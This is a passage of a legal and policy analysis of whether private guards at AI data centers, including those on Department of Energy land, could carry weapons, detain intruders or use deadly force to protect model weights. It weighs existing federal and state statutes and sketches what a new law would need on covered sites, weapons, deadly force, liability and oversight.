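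Restricted Data is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act's definition covers data on the design of nuclear weapons, whether or not the government produced it. If a commercial model contained usable warhead designs, DOE might argue that its weights were Restricted Data, but it is unclear whether the definition covers weights from which a user could extract such data. If it does, taking the weights to help a foreign country could be a crime under the Act, and section 161k allows an arrest for that crime even if the United States owns nothing at the site. DOE would still have to authorize the guard first, so the conditions on contractors, property and facilities would apply.

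A company that does classified work needs a facility security clearance, which allows it to receive and keep classified information. The federal rules for cleared contractors require approved storage, and often alarms and people who respond to them. They do not give those people any more authority than an ordinary guard has to carry firearms, make arrests or use force. If a guard at a cleared company catches a spy in the server hall, the company must usually rely on the state's citizen's arrest law until the FBI or the police arrive.

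### Data centers on Department of Energy land

In April 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) identified 16 of its sites that could host AI data centers. It then chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina as the first four, according to a department announcement. DOE sought proposals for the Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River sites that September, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), and for Paducah in November.

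Some of these projects have moved quickly. On July 29, 2026, DOE announced that the investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a data center campus at Paducah with more than $100 billion of private money (DOE, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). At Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio that was not among the four, a consortium led by SoftBank plans a 10-gigawatt data center, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt site. The selection was not a final award (NNSA, 2026).

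DOE has turned down the Oak Ridge proposals for now but has not ruled out data centers there later, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. In late August 2026 the department was still working to complete and sign the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.

DOE's announcements on Paducah and Savannah River do not mention guards, although the Savannah River lease must pass security evaluations. The Oak Ridge solicitation is a better guide to what DOE expects, though its leases elsewhere may differ. Under the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the lease would cover only the land, with no government services unless the tenant negotiated them, so the tenant would have to supply its own guards by default. Neither Oak Ridge tract had "site-specific security protocols or access restrictions", and the one beside the national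 laboratory was outside the laboratory's fence. DOE could require the tenant to build a fence at its own cost. All activity on the land would have to comply with federal, state and local law.

The Department of Energy (DOE) set more detailed conditions on foreign influence than on intruders. Bidders had to be majority American-owned. The draft clauses would require tenants to notify DOE in advance of certain foreign investors and of drones or internet-connected equipment from a "foreign country of concern". DOE could terminate the lease if it could not reduce a risk enough.

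Federal technical guidance does not yet fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves the site perimeter, the building and its personnel to a separate initiative.

### Whether DOE could arm a tenant's guards

Leasing DOE land brings a company slightly closer to coverage under section 161k. The United States owns the land, but under the Oak Ridge terms the tenant would own the data center, so it is debatable whether the "facility" belongs to the government. The servers and weights would still be private property.

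The tenant would also have to be a DOE contractor. A lease is a contract, but "contractors" in section 161k more naturally means companies that do work for the agency. An anti-kickback clause in DOE's solicitation defines "prime contract" to include the lease, but only for that clause, and the solicitation did not oblige DOE to buy anything from the project. If Oak Ridge National Laboratory had later rented computing there, as DOE hoped it might from October 2028, the argument for arming guards in the rented part would have been much stronger. At Paducah, an AI company might be a customer of the developer, Brookfield, and have no agreement with DOE. Brookfield was still discussing the space with possible customers when WTOP News reported on the project.

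The tenant could instead ask DOE to protect the site. DOE expects its cleanup of Paducah to last until 2065, so it will have its own property to protect near the data center for decades. Its guards could patrol the leased land if the lease provided for it. The department could also extend its trespass rules (10 CFR part 860) to that land by publishing a notice and posting signs. Trespass there would then be an offense under the Atomic Energy Act, and DOE's guards could arrest an intruder at the fence, before the intruder reached any model weights. Another paragraph of section 161 of the Act lets DOE use local government personnel with their government's consent, so sheriff's deputies could do some of this work using their ordinary police powers.

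The same trespass rules forbid anyone to bring a dangerous weapon onto posted land without authorization. A tenant would therefore need DOE's permission to arm its own guards there, even if state licenses allowed them to carry the same guns on private land.

The Savannah River project would start with natural gas and move to nuclear power, and a reactor on the site would complicate the question of guards' authority. If the NRC licensed the reactor, its operator could apply for special weapons under section 161A. If DOE authorized the reactor under a contract, the operator's guards would have a better claim to authority under section 161k. In either case the guards would be there to protect the reactor, and their authority would not automatically extend to the data center beside it.

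### Who makes the law on federal land

Federal ownership of land does not settle which government's criminal law applies there. Lawyers distinguish three main arrangements:

- **Exclusive jurisdiction.** Only the federal government makes law for the land, apart from state laws that Congress has adopted or allowed to continue.
- **Concurrent jurisdiction.** Federal and state criminal law both apply in full.
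- **Proprietary jurisdiction.** The United States owns the land much as a private owner would, so state law applies, although Congress can still make rules to protect federal property.

The federal government has exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction over land only if the state consented or gave up some of its authority, or if the federal government kept that jurisdiction when the state joined the Union. Since 1940, a federal agency must also formally accept jurisdiction over land it acquires, and courts presume that it has not if there is no record of acceptance. Neighboring parcels at one DOE site can therefore fall under different jurisdiction, so a tenant has to check the history of its own parcel.

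The type of federal jurisdiction over a site could decide whether a guard goes to prison. On land under exclusive federal jurisdiction, prosecutors would charge an unlawful killing under the federal murder statute, and a federal court would apply federal defenses, which generally do not allow killing just to save movable property. A guard on private land in Texas may have a state-law defense for shooting a thief who flees at night with the company's drive. On an exclusive federal enclave in Texas, the same guard would probably lose that defense. Under proprietary jurisdiction, the Texas rule would still apply.

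None of these arrangements makes the tenant's guards federal officers. Jurisdiction determines which laws apply in a place, but a guard's public powers come from a statute or an appointment. Yellowstone National Park, for example, is under exclusive federal jurisdiction, but a night guard hired by a hotel there is still a private employee. The guard at a leased data center also has no federal instruction to use force, and so has little basis for claiming the immunity from state prosecution based on *Neagle*.

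### Deputies, contract guards and troops

The other federal routes differ in who must act and in the powers they supply.

| Route | Who must act | Weapon | Arrest | Deadly force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputation of the company's guards | US Marshals Service, usually at a federal agency's request | Yes | Federal crimes, within the stated purpose | To protect people |
| Federal Protective Service contract guards | Department of Homeland Security | Yes, subject to state licensing | Detention only | To protect people |
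| Federal officers | The officers' agency | Yes | Yes, for federal crimes | To protect people |
| Federal troops | The President, or commanders in rare emergencies | Military weapons | Only under an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act | Military rules, which could cover designated weights |
| National Guard under state command | The governor | Military weapons | As state law provides | As state law and the governor's orders provide |

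Deputation would suit the theft of a model better than section 161k in one respect, because a special deputy marshal's arrest power can extend to theft of trade secrets. A company guard with that power could stop an employee who had copied the weights without breaking in or taking a government drive. But a federal reason for the appointment would be hard to find because, unlike Elon Musk's bodyguards, guards at a private data center have no federal official to protect. The Marshals Service could try to treat the weights as the federal interest, but that would go well beyond its usual practice and might not survive a legal challenge.

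The Federal Protective Service, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects federal buildings, mostly with armed guards from private security firms. Its governing statute, 40 U.S.C. 1315, covers property that the federal government owns, occupies or secures. If a federal agency rented a floor of a data center, the Service could post guards there. A court would be unlikely to read "secures" to cover any private building where the Service posts a guard, because that would let the Service create its own jurisdiction.

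Contract guards at federal buildings have fewer powers than federal officers. The statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security designate department employees to carry firearms and make arrests. Contract guards are not employees, so they carry guns under state licenses and the terms of their contract, and may detain a suspect until an officer arrives. An AI company that obtained these guards would get federal supervision and some federal money, but the guards would have roughly the same legal powers as those from a good security firm.

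Federal officers have full powers, but protecting private property from burglars is not ordinarily their job. FBI agents can arrest someone for economic espionage or trade secret theft anywhere in the country. If the bureau learned that a foreign intelligence service planned to raid a data center, agents could wait inside for the burglars. The agents would leave when the investigation ended, and the company would have no right to make them stay.

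Troops face a stricter limit. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers who searched visitors and arrested thieves at a private data center would normally be enforcing civilian law. The Insurrection Act is the broadest exception, but it covers rebellion and obstruction or violence serious enough to hinder enforcement of the law, not the threat of a burglary. When President Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles in June 2025, he relied on another statute and assigned the troops to protect federal personnel, functions and property.

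Congress has made an exception for nuclear material. In an emergency involving theft of the material, 18 U.S.C. 831 lets the Attorney General ask the Defense Department for help, and soldiers who help may search and arrest people. No similar provision covers a stolen AI model.

The President could have the weights designated as an asset vital to national security, which would let military personnel use deadly force to prevent their theft. Only this route could clearly allow a guard to shoot an unarmed thief to protect the weights. But the designation comes from a Defense Department directive on the use of force, so it does not by itself authorize the department to post soldiers at a private company's site. Posting them there would be easier to justify if the military owned the copy being guarded or depended on the model for its operations, because courts generally let troops protect the military's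 own property and functions.

In wartime, the Posse Comitatus Act does not restrict soldiers from repelling a foreign commando raid, because they are defending the country. During the Second World War, the Army also enrolled guards at many private war plants as auxiliary military police. It did so in a declared war, at factories that made its weapons.

A governor has more freedom than the President to use troops in peacetime, because the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to the National Guard under state command. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several governors posted Guard members at nuclear power plants. A governor could do the same at a data center if state law allowed it, but a state would find it hard to keep Guard members there for years because they leave their civilian jobs to serve.

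## New laws that would authorize armed guards at AI facilities

An AI company that wants guards with federal powers must currently persuade a federal official to supply them under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Congress or a state legislature could write a law for AI sites, but nobody appears to have drafted one. The main proposals for protecting AI models cover buildings, computers and staff, and barely address what a guard may do to an intruder.

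### What current proposals cover

The most detailed proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose members include security engineers from AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for "Security Level 5", RAND's term for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

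Under the draft, any computer that can reach a protected model would stay in a "Red Zone", a space built to US standards for intelligence secrets, with interlocking doors at every entrance. After an alarm, somebody must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. An owner that cannot count on the police to arrive that fast would need its own responders. But the draft's rules on buildings and physical protection do not specify who responds, whether they carry guns or what force they may use. The only guards in those rules are people who might operate the doors. Thiergart and colleagues do suggest that companies may need "new statutory authority" to vet staff.

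RAND's August 2026 proposal for secure data centers relies on one-way network links and simple components that engineers can check mathematically. Its published summary lists restricted physical access as an operating constraint but does not mention guards. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves the site perimeter to a separate initiative, and private companies would be free to ignore the draft. Tomlinson had earlier compared existing security standards with the needs of AI training sites in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). That paper's summary says the standards rarely require enough protection against signals that leak from equipment, and it does not discuss guards' powers.

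*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, recommends that the federal government set minimum standards for physical security and designate AI data centers as a separate critical infrastructure sector. Because AI data centers lack that status, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. The report makes no recommendation about guards' weapons or use of force.

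Congress has several relevant bills:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia introduced in May, would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to produce a strategy for defending important data centers against "external breaches from malefactors". The strategy could recommend armed guards, but the bill would not give them any powers.
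- A June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would have government auditors examine how companies protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- Another bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a security playbook with recommendations for protecting weights, ExecutiveGov reported.
- Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 would require developers to give the NSA access to the most capable models 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The law firm thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

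None of these bills would change when a guard may carry a gun, detain somebody or shoot. The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act would let a private site's staff use force, but only against drones. No state appears to have considered a bill on armed guards at data centers. The federal requirements for data center developers listed in WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) concern foreign investment, sensitive data and exports. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (November 2026), Rajic was still urging policymakers to consider protecting data center buildings.

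### Three laws to borrow from

A drafter could start from section 161k, section 161A or Arizona's statute on nuclear guards, each of which contains some of what an AI law would need.

| Element | Section 161k | Section 161A | Arizona's nuclear statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered site | Facility that the United States owns or has under contract | Facility that the NRC designates | Commercial nuclear station and its fenced yards |
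| Covered asset | Property under US jurisdiction | Radioactive material or other property that the NRC finds significant | None named |
| Regulator | DOE or the NRC | NRC, under guidelines the Attorney General approves | None, because the NRC already regulates the plant |
| Weapons | Firearms that the agency authorizes | Can override state weapons bans and the federal machine gun ban | No special provision |
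| Arrest | Listed federal crimes | None | Detention to summon the police |
| Deadly force | Left to DOE's regulation | Left to state law | To defend people and to prevent listed crimes |
| Training and vetting | Left to DOE's rules | Required training and an FBI check | Left to the NRC |
| Liability | No provision | No provision | Guards immune from suits over justified force |
| Oversight | Attorney General approves the guidelines on arrests | NRC rules and inspections | Left to the NRC and prosecutors |

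Arizona's statute can be short because the NRC already sets the plant's requirements for security and guard training. A state that copied the statute and replaced "nuclear generating station" with "data center" would give guards unusual freedom to use force without imposing any of those requirements.

### Covered sites and models

A law on guards would do better to cover the rooms where a usable copy of a protected model is stored or runs, along with the building and fenced land around them, than to define the sites by electricity demand. Warner's S. 5054, a separate bill on taxes and public disclosure, covers data centers that demand 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI. That kind of threshold would be easy to use for guards too, but it would be a poor fit because a small laboratory can hold a complete copy of a model and a huge data center may hold none worth stealing.

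The owner should have to apply for coverage, and the regulator should be able to refuse if a gunfight at the site would endanger too many other people. Thiergart and colleagues expect their secure network to extend to offices in places such as San Francisco. A shared office tower would be a poor place to authorize a rifle team, even if the computers inside could access the same model as those in a remote data center.

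The law would also have to define what the guards are protecting. The U.S. House of Representatives draft defines an AI model as its weights. That definition is clear, but it covers spam filters as well as the most dangerous models. S. 5061 adds a test of capability and would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board based at NIST would develop the tests and revise them periodically, so a model could no longer be covered once better models were freely available.

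That definition would work for deciding which sites may have armed guards, but it is too broad for deciding when the guards may shoot, because it includes economic harm. If the law allowed deadly force to stop a theft at all, it would need a much shorter list, limited to models that tests had shown could substantially help someone kill many people. Neither list should include published weights or research ideas, although research ideas can be as valuable as weights. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart pointed out that such an idea may be only a couple of lines of code, and a guard could not recognize it on a drive or a sheet of paper.

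Neither section 161k nor section 161A currently covers privately owned model weights. To cover them under section 161k, Congress would have to remove the requirements for federal property and a federal contract. Under section 161A, it would have to add weights to the protected property and let the regulator authorize weapons for purposes beyond those concerning nuclear materials and facilities.

### The regulator

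No federal agency licenses companies to hold model weights. The NRC can threaten a reactor's license if its guards are badly trained, but the only comparable thing an AI regulator could withdraw would be the guards' special powers, unless Congress also required a license to hold the most dangerous models.

Congress could have the board at NIST decide which models qualify and have the Department of Energy (DOE), which already writes rules for contractors' guards, approve the sites and their guard forces. DOE would have a conflict of interest, since it leases its own land to AI developers and wants those projects to succeed. The Department of Homeland Security, which the American Security Project prefers as the lead agency for data centers, would avoid that conflict but has less experience protecting sites against theft by an armed force.

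Congress should also set a deadline for the implementing rules. The NRC took almost 18 years to issue its final rule under section 161A. If an AI law took as long to implement, the models that prompted it would be obsolete before any guard could use the new authority.

### Weapons and detention

Owners in Texas and Arizona could give licensed guards semiautomatic rifles without a new law. The weapons provision would matter mostly in states such as California and New York, and it could follow section 161A by letting the regulator override a state ban for particular weapons at a particular site. The provision could leave out machine guns. Licensees have shown little interest in them even at nuclear plants, and some data centers are close to homes. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's office (2026) said some of his constituents lived within 100 feet of one. The regulator should therefore require an assessment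 of where stray bullets might land even for ordinary rifles, as the NRC does for machine guns.

Section 161k is a poor model for arrest powers because its list of crimes depends on federal property. Congress could replace that list with trade secret theft, economic espionage, computer intrusion and a new federal offense of trespassing at a designated AI site. A simpler choice is a power like Arizona's, which lets guards detain someone until the police arrive if they act on a reasonable belief, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. A detention power is also less likely than full arrest powers to make guards state actors.

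Arizona's detention section would need two changes for an AI site. It applies only on the station's premises, so the new law would have to extend to a thief in direct flight from the site. The new law should also let a guard take a storage device, seal it and give it to the police, but not search it, because the detained person may be an employee carrying private files or a visitor who has done nothing wrong.

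### When guards could shoot

Neither federal law sets a standard for deadly force, so an AI law would have to state one in the statute itself.

A cautious version would let a guard use deadly force only if lesser means had failed or clearly could not work, and only for one of three purposes:

1. To defend a person against imminent death or serious injury.
2. To stop someone whom the guard can see has a firearm or explosive from entering, or remaining in, a room that holds a protected model, after an order to surrender if there is time to give one.
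3. To stop the escape of someone who used or threatened deadly force during the raid and still appears to pose a significant threat of serious harm.

The provision on armed intruders would cover most of the situations that self-defense law now handles badly. A guard could stop a man with a rifle at the vault door without waiting for him to raise it. The escape provision would cover flight, which Arizona's nuclear statute does not mention. That provision follows *Tennessee v. Garner*, so it should remain lawful even if a court treated the guards as state actors.

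A broader version would add a fourth purpose: to stop anyone, armed or not, from escaping with a usable copy of a model on the short list. The federal precedent is DOE's rule for plutonium, and the closest state precedent concerns prisons. The Arizona Legislature's *Justification; use of reasonable and necessary means; definition* (section 13-416) lets a private prison contractor's security officer use "all reasonable and necessary means, including deadly force" to prevent a prisoner from escaping. Read literally, it lets the officer shoot a fleeing prisoner who threatens nobody. The section also covers hostage-taking and attempts to kill or seriously injure someone.

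Section 13-416 shows that a state can let a private employee kill to prevent something other than immediate violence. It is a weaker precedent for protecting model weights than it first appears, because it applies only to contractors that hold prisoners under a government contract. The government has already decided that the prisoner must stay in custody, and the officer normally knows that, while a guard who sees a stranger running toward a fence has no such decision to rely on. A private prison officer's use of force is also generally subject to the Constitution, whatever the state statute allows.

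### Training, liability and oversight

The law could require guards to meet a training standard, as Arizona's section 13-416 does for private prison officers. Arizona requires at least the American Correctional Association's minimum standards. No comparable body sets standards for armed response at data centers, so the regulator would have to write its own, probably by adapting DOE's or the NRC's.

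The SL5 draft lets only people with the highest of its five clearance levels enter Red Zones without an escort. A response team cannot wait for an escort during an attack, so its members would need that clearance or the standard would need an exception for emergencies. An attacker could exploit an exception by setting off an alarm to get a corrupt guard inside. Giving the guards the highest clearance is probably easier, since they are a small group. Thiergart argued in *Security* that government clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, but neither problem has to apply to guards. Congress could also authorize FBI checks, as in section 161A. Federal law does not now require background checks for staff at AI data centers in general, according to the American Security Project.

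A federal piracy law is a better model for liability than the immunities in Arizona and Kansas. Under 46 U.S.C. 8107, people who use or authorize force to defend an American ship against pirates are immune from damages for injuring the pirates if they followed the government's rules on force. An AI law could likewise protect guards who followed the regulator's rules. It could leave the company liable for poor training and require it to compensate any bystander its guards injured, even if no one was careless. The company would then have a financial reason to avoid gunfights.

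The oversight provisions would need the most new text, because the nuclear laws rely on agencies that already inspect the sites. The regulator should approve the rules of engagement so that an owner could not adopt looser ones on its own. The company should have to report every time a guard pointed or fired a gun, and an outside agency should investigate every shooting. The authority should also expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Legislators now have little evidence of how often armed guards would be useful, because data centers rarely report physical intrusions, since no law generally requires it. Several years of reports would provide that evidence.

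### A state law or a federal one

A state could enact most of this faster than Congress could. States define homicide, self-defense, arrest and private lawsuits within their borders, and they can exempt guards from their own weapons bans. If Texas or Virginia passed a law like Arizona's, a guard there could rely on it in state court immediately. A company with facilities in several states would face different rules in each, as nuclear operators do now.

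A state could not override the federal ban on new machine guns, the federal registration requirement for short-barreled rifles, the federal rules on who may have a gun, or the federal laws against disabling drones and jamming radio signals. Courts have been unwilling to exempt private owners from the machine gun ban merely because a government approved of their guns. If guards became state actors, state law also could not protect them from federal suits over unconstitutional force. State constitutions impose limits too. Arizona's, for example, forbids the legislature to abolish the right to sue for injuries, so a very broad immunity from suit might fail there.

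Congress can override state law, but only under a power the Constitution grants it. Such a power was easy to find for nuclear sites because the government at first owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium. A law on guarding private model weights would probably have to rest on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, with national defense as a supporting reason. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because the ban had too little to do with commerce. A law about businesses that sell computing across the country would be much easier to defend, particularly if it covered only models used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce. The federal law on trade secret theft contains a similar limit.

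Congress has used this power for private guards before. The Armored Car Industry Reciprocity Act of 1993 entitles armored car crews who hold a valid weapons license from one state to carry their weapons at work in other states. The act does not change state law on when guards may shoot people, so a federal standard for deadly force would go further.

The wording would also matter, because the Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may displace state law by regulating private people but may not give orders to state legislatures. A provision that "a guard may use deadly force" in certain circumstances would therefore be safer than one forbidding states to prosecute guards. Congress should also expressly let guards move a state prosecution to federal court, because the Court held in *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007) that a company does not qualify for such a transfer under the existing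 statute merely by complying with detailed federal regulation.

Congress could not order local police to defend an AI facility, because *Printz v. United States* (1997) bars it from forcing local officers to carry out federal programs. It could pay them to take part.

### Weights that leave over a network

The case for a new law rests largely on the scale of the threat. IAPS argues that AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced states, and RAND has argued that adequately securing model weights could require far more investment than companies are likely to make on their current path. However, armed guards cannot stop someone in another country from copying a model remotely.

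Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, for example, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about three months. Thieves who could not get a model out over the network would have more reason to break into the building, so good network security makes guards more useful.

The same design weakens the argument for shooting a thief who runs. Large transfers would travel on encrypted media, and models would be decrypted only inside the chips. A thief who ran off with a drive could not read it unless an accomplice had the keys. To get a readable copy, intruders would probably have to force employees to help or occupy the room for some time, and the cautious version of the law would let a guard use deadly force against them if they were armed. The broader version would be most useful at badly designed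 sites, where the owner could solve the problem more cheaply by encrypting its drives.

Insiders would remain a danger even with armed guards, because an employee who is allowed to be in the room may give a guard no reason to intervene. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders.

Guards can also protect the people and equipment at a site, whether or not anyone can copy its models. Thiergart warned in *Security* that as automated research sped up, rival countries would have stronger reasons to sabotage each other's AI projects, even if they no longer needed to steal. But most servers can be replaced, so the risk of sabotage in an empty server hall is a reason to arm guards against armed saboteurs, but not to let them shoot someone who is only damaging equipment.

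### Killing to protect information

A supporter of the broader version could argue from expected deaths. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that whoever receives a stolen model would use it to kill 10,000 people, and a 50% chance that shooting the thief would prevent this. On average the shot would save five lives (0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000) and take one. The supporter could add that the thief chose to take part and could have stopped when the guard shouted a warning.

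The result depends on numbers nobody knows and on how often guards would be wrong. If they shot nine harmless people for every real thief, ten people would die to save five. The nine might include an employee with the wrong drive, a contractor who did not hear the warning or a burglar who thought he was stealing ordinary computer parts.

Even favorable numbers would not settle whether deadly force is justified, because the same arithmetic could justify killing a careless engineer who was about to leave a server exposed, and few people would accept that. Self-defense law normally requires the person killed to pose a threat himself, and a small chance that a stranger will later commit murder is not enough. Legislators who accept the exception for nuclear theft could still extend it to weights, but the case is stronger for the cautious version, which does not require guards to guess what a drive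 contains.

### Protesters and trespassers

The intruders guards meet will seldom be foreign agents. The American Security Project expects Americans to be more likely than foreign states to physically attack domestic data centers. It reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, an Israeli news article on American opposition to AI, describes a CNN investigation which found that police in dozens of communities had responded to threats over data centers more than 100 times in the past year. The threats almost never led to violence, though somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis council member.

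False alarms are another risk. In April, a handwritten note at an Amazon data center construction site in Manassas, Virginia, warned that pipe bombs would explode within half an hour. Workers fled, but the threat was a hoax. A nervous guard who had just read such a note might shoot a trespasser for carrying a backpack. The provision on armed intruders should therefore require the guard to see the weapon, and should apply at the protected rooms rather than at the outer fence.

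The drafter should also leave out the provision in Arizona's nuclear statute that lets a guard threaten deadly force in response to merely "potential" violence. That may be tolerable at a reactor, where few people wander in, but at a data center with a weekly protest outside, it could lead to guards pointing rifles at a crowd.

### Who controls the guards

A private force takes orders from people with a commercial interest in how it behaves. Pennsylvania's Coal and Iron Police showed the harm this can cause. An AI company might be tempted to use its guards against employees as well as burglars. An employee leaving with evidence that the company concealed a dangerous model may look exactly like someone stealing the model.

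Federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. A law authorizing armed guards at AI facilities should preserve that protection, forbid guards from examining a detained employee's files, and make it an offense for the company to use its special powers to obstruct a report. Outside approval of the guards' rules of engagement would also help. Even with these measures, the owner would still influence hiring, pay and promotion, which is how employers teach guards what they want.

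### Leaving force to the government

Congress could avoid much of this problem by reserving the special powers for government officers. It could create a federal force for designated AI sites, as Britain did for its civil nuclear plants, and charge the owners for it. The officers would have full powers of arrest, federal rules on deadly force and a stronger claim to immunity from state prosecution. They would also answer to officials rather than to the company. But the force would take years to build, and a company might not want federal officers permanently stationed where it develops its products. The government would also gain influence over the company because it could threaten to withdraw the officers.

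For now the responsibility falls on local police. Police1's October 2026 commentary *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* warns that having private security and a corporate emergency plan does not mean the local department has the staff, training or information to respond. It recommends that companies involve police chiefs and sheriffs in planning before an emergency, which would cost little and require no new law.

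However, joint planning would not shorten the drive to a remote site or prepare patrol officers to fight a trained team. Private guards with rifles would probably also lose to foreign commandos, so the military would have to repel such an attack. Good doors and ordinary guards who can detain a lone burglar for the police are usually enough to stop him. Special powers for private guards would be most useful against armed criminals or a foreign state's hired agents, if the guards could hold them off until the police arrived.
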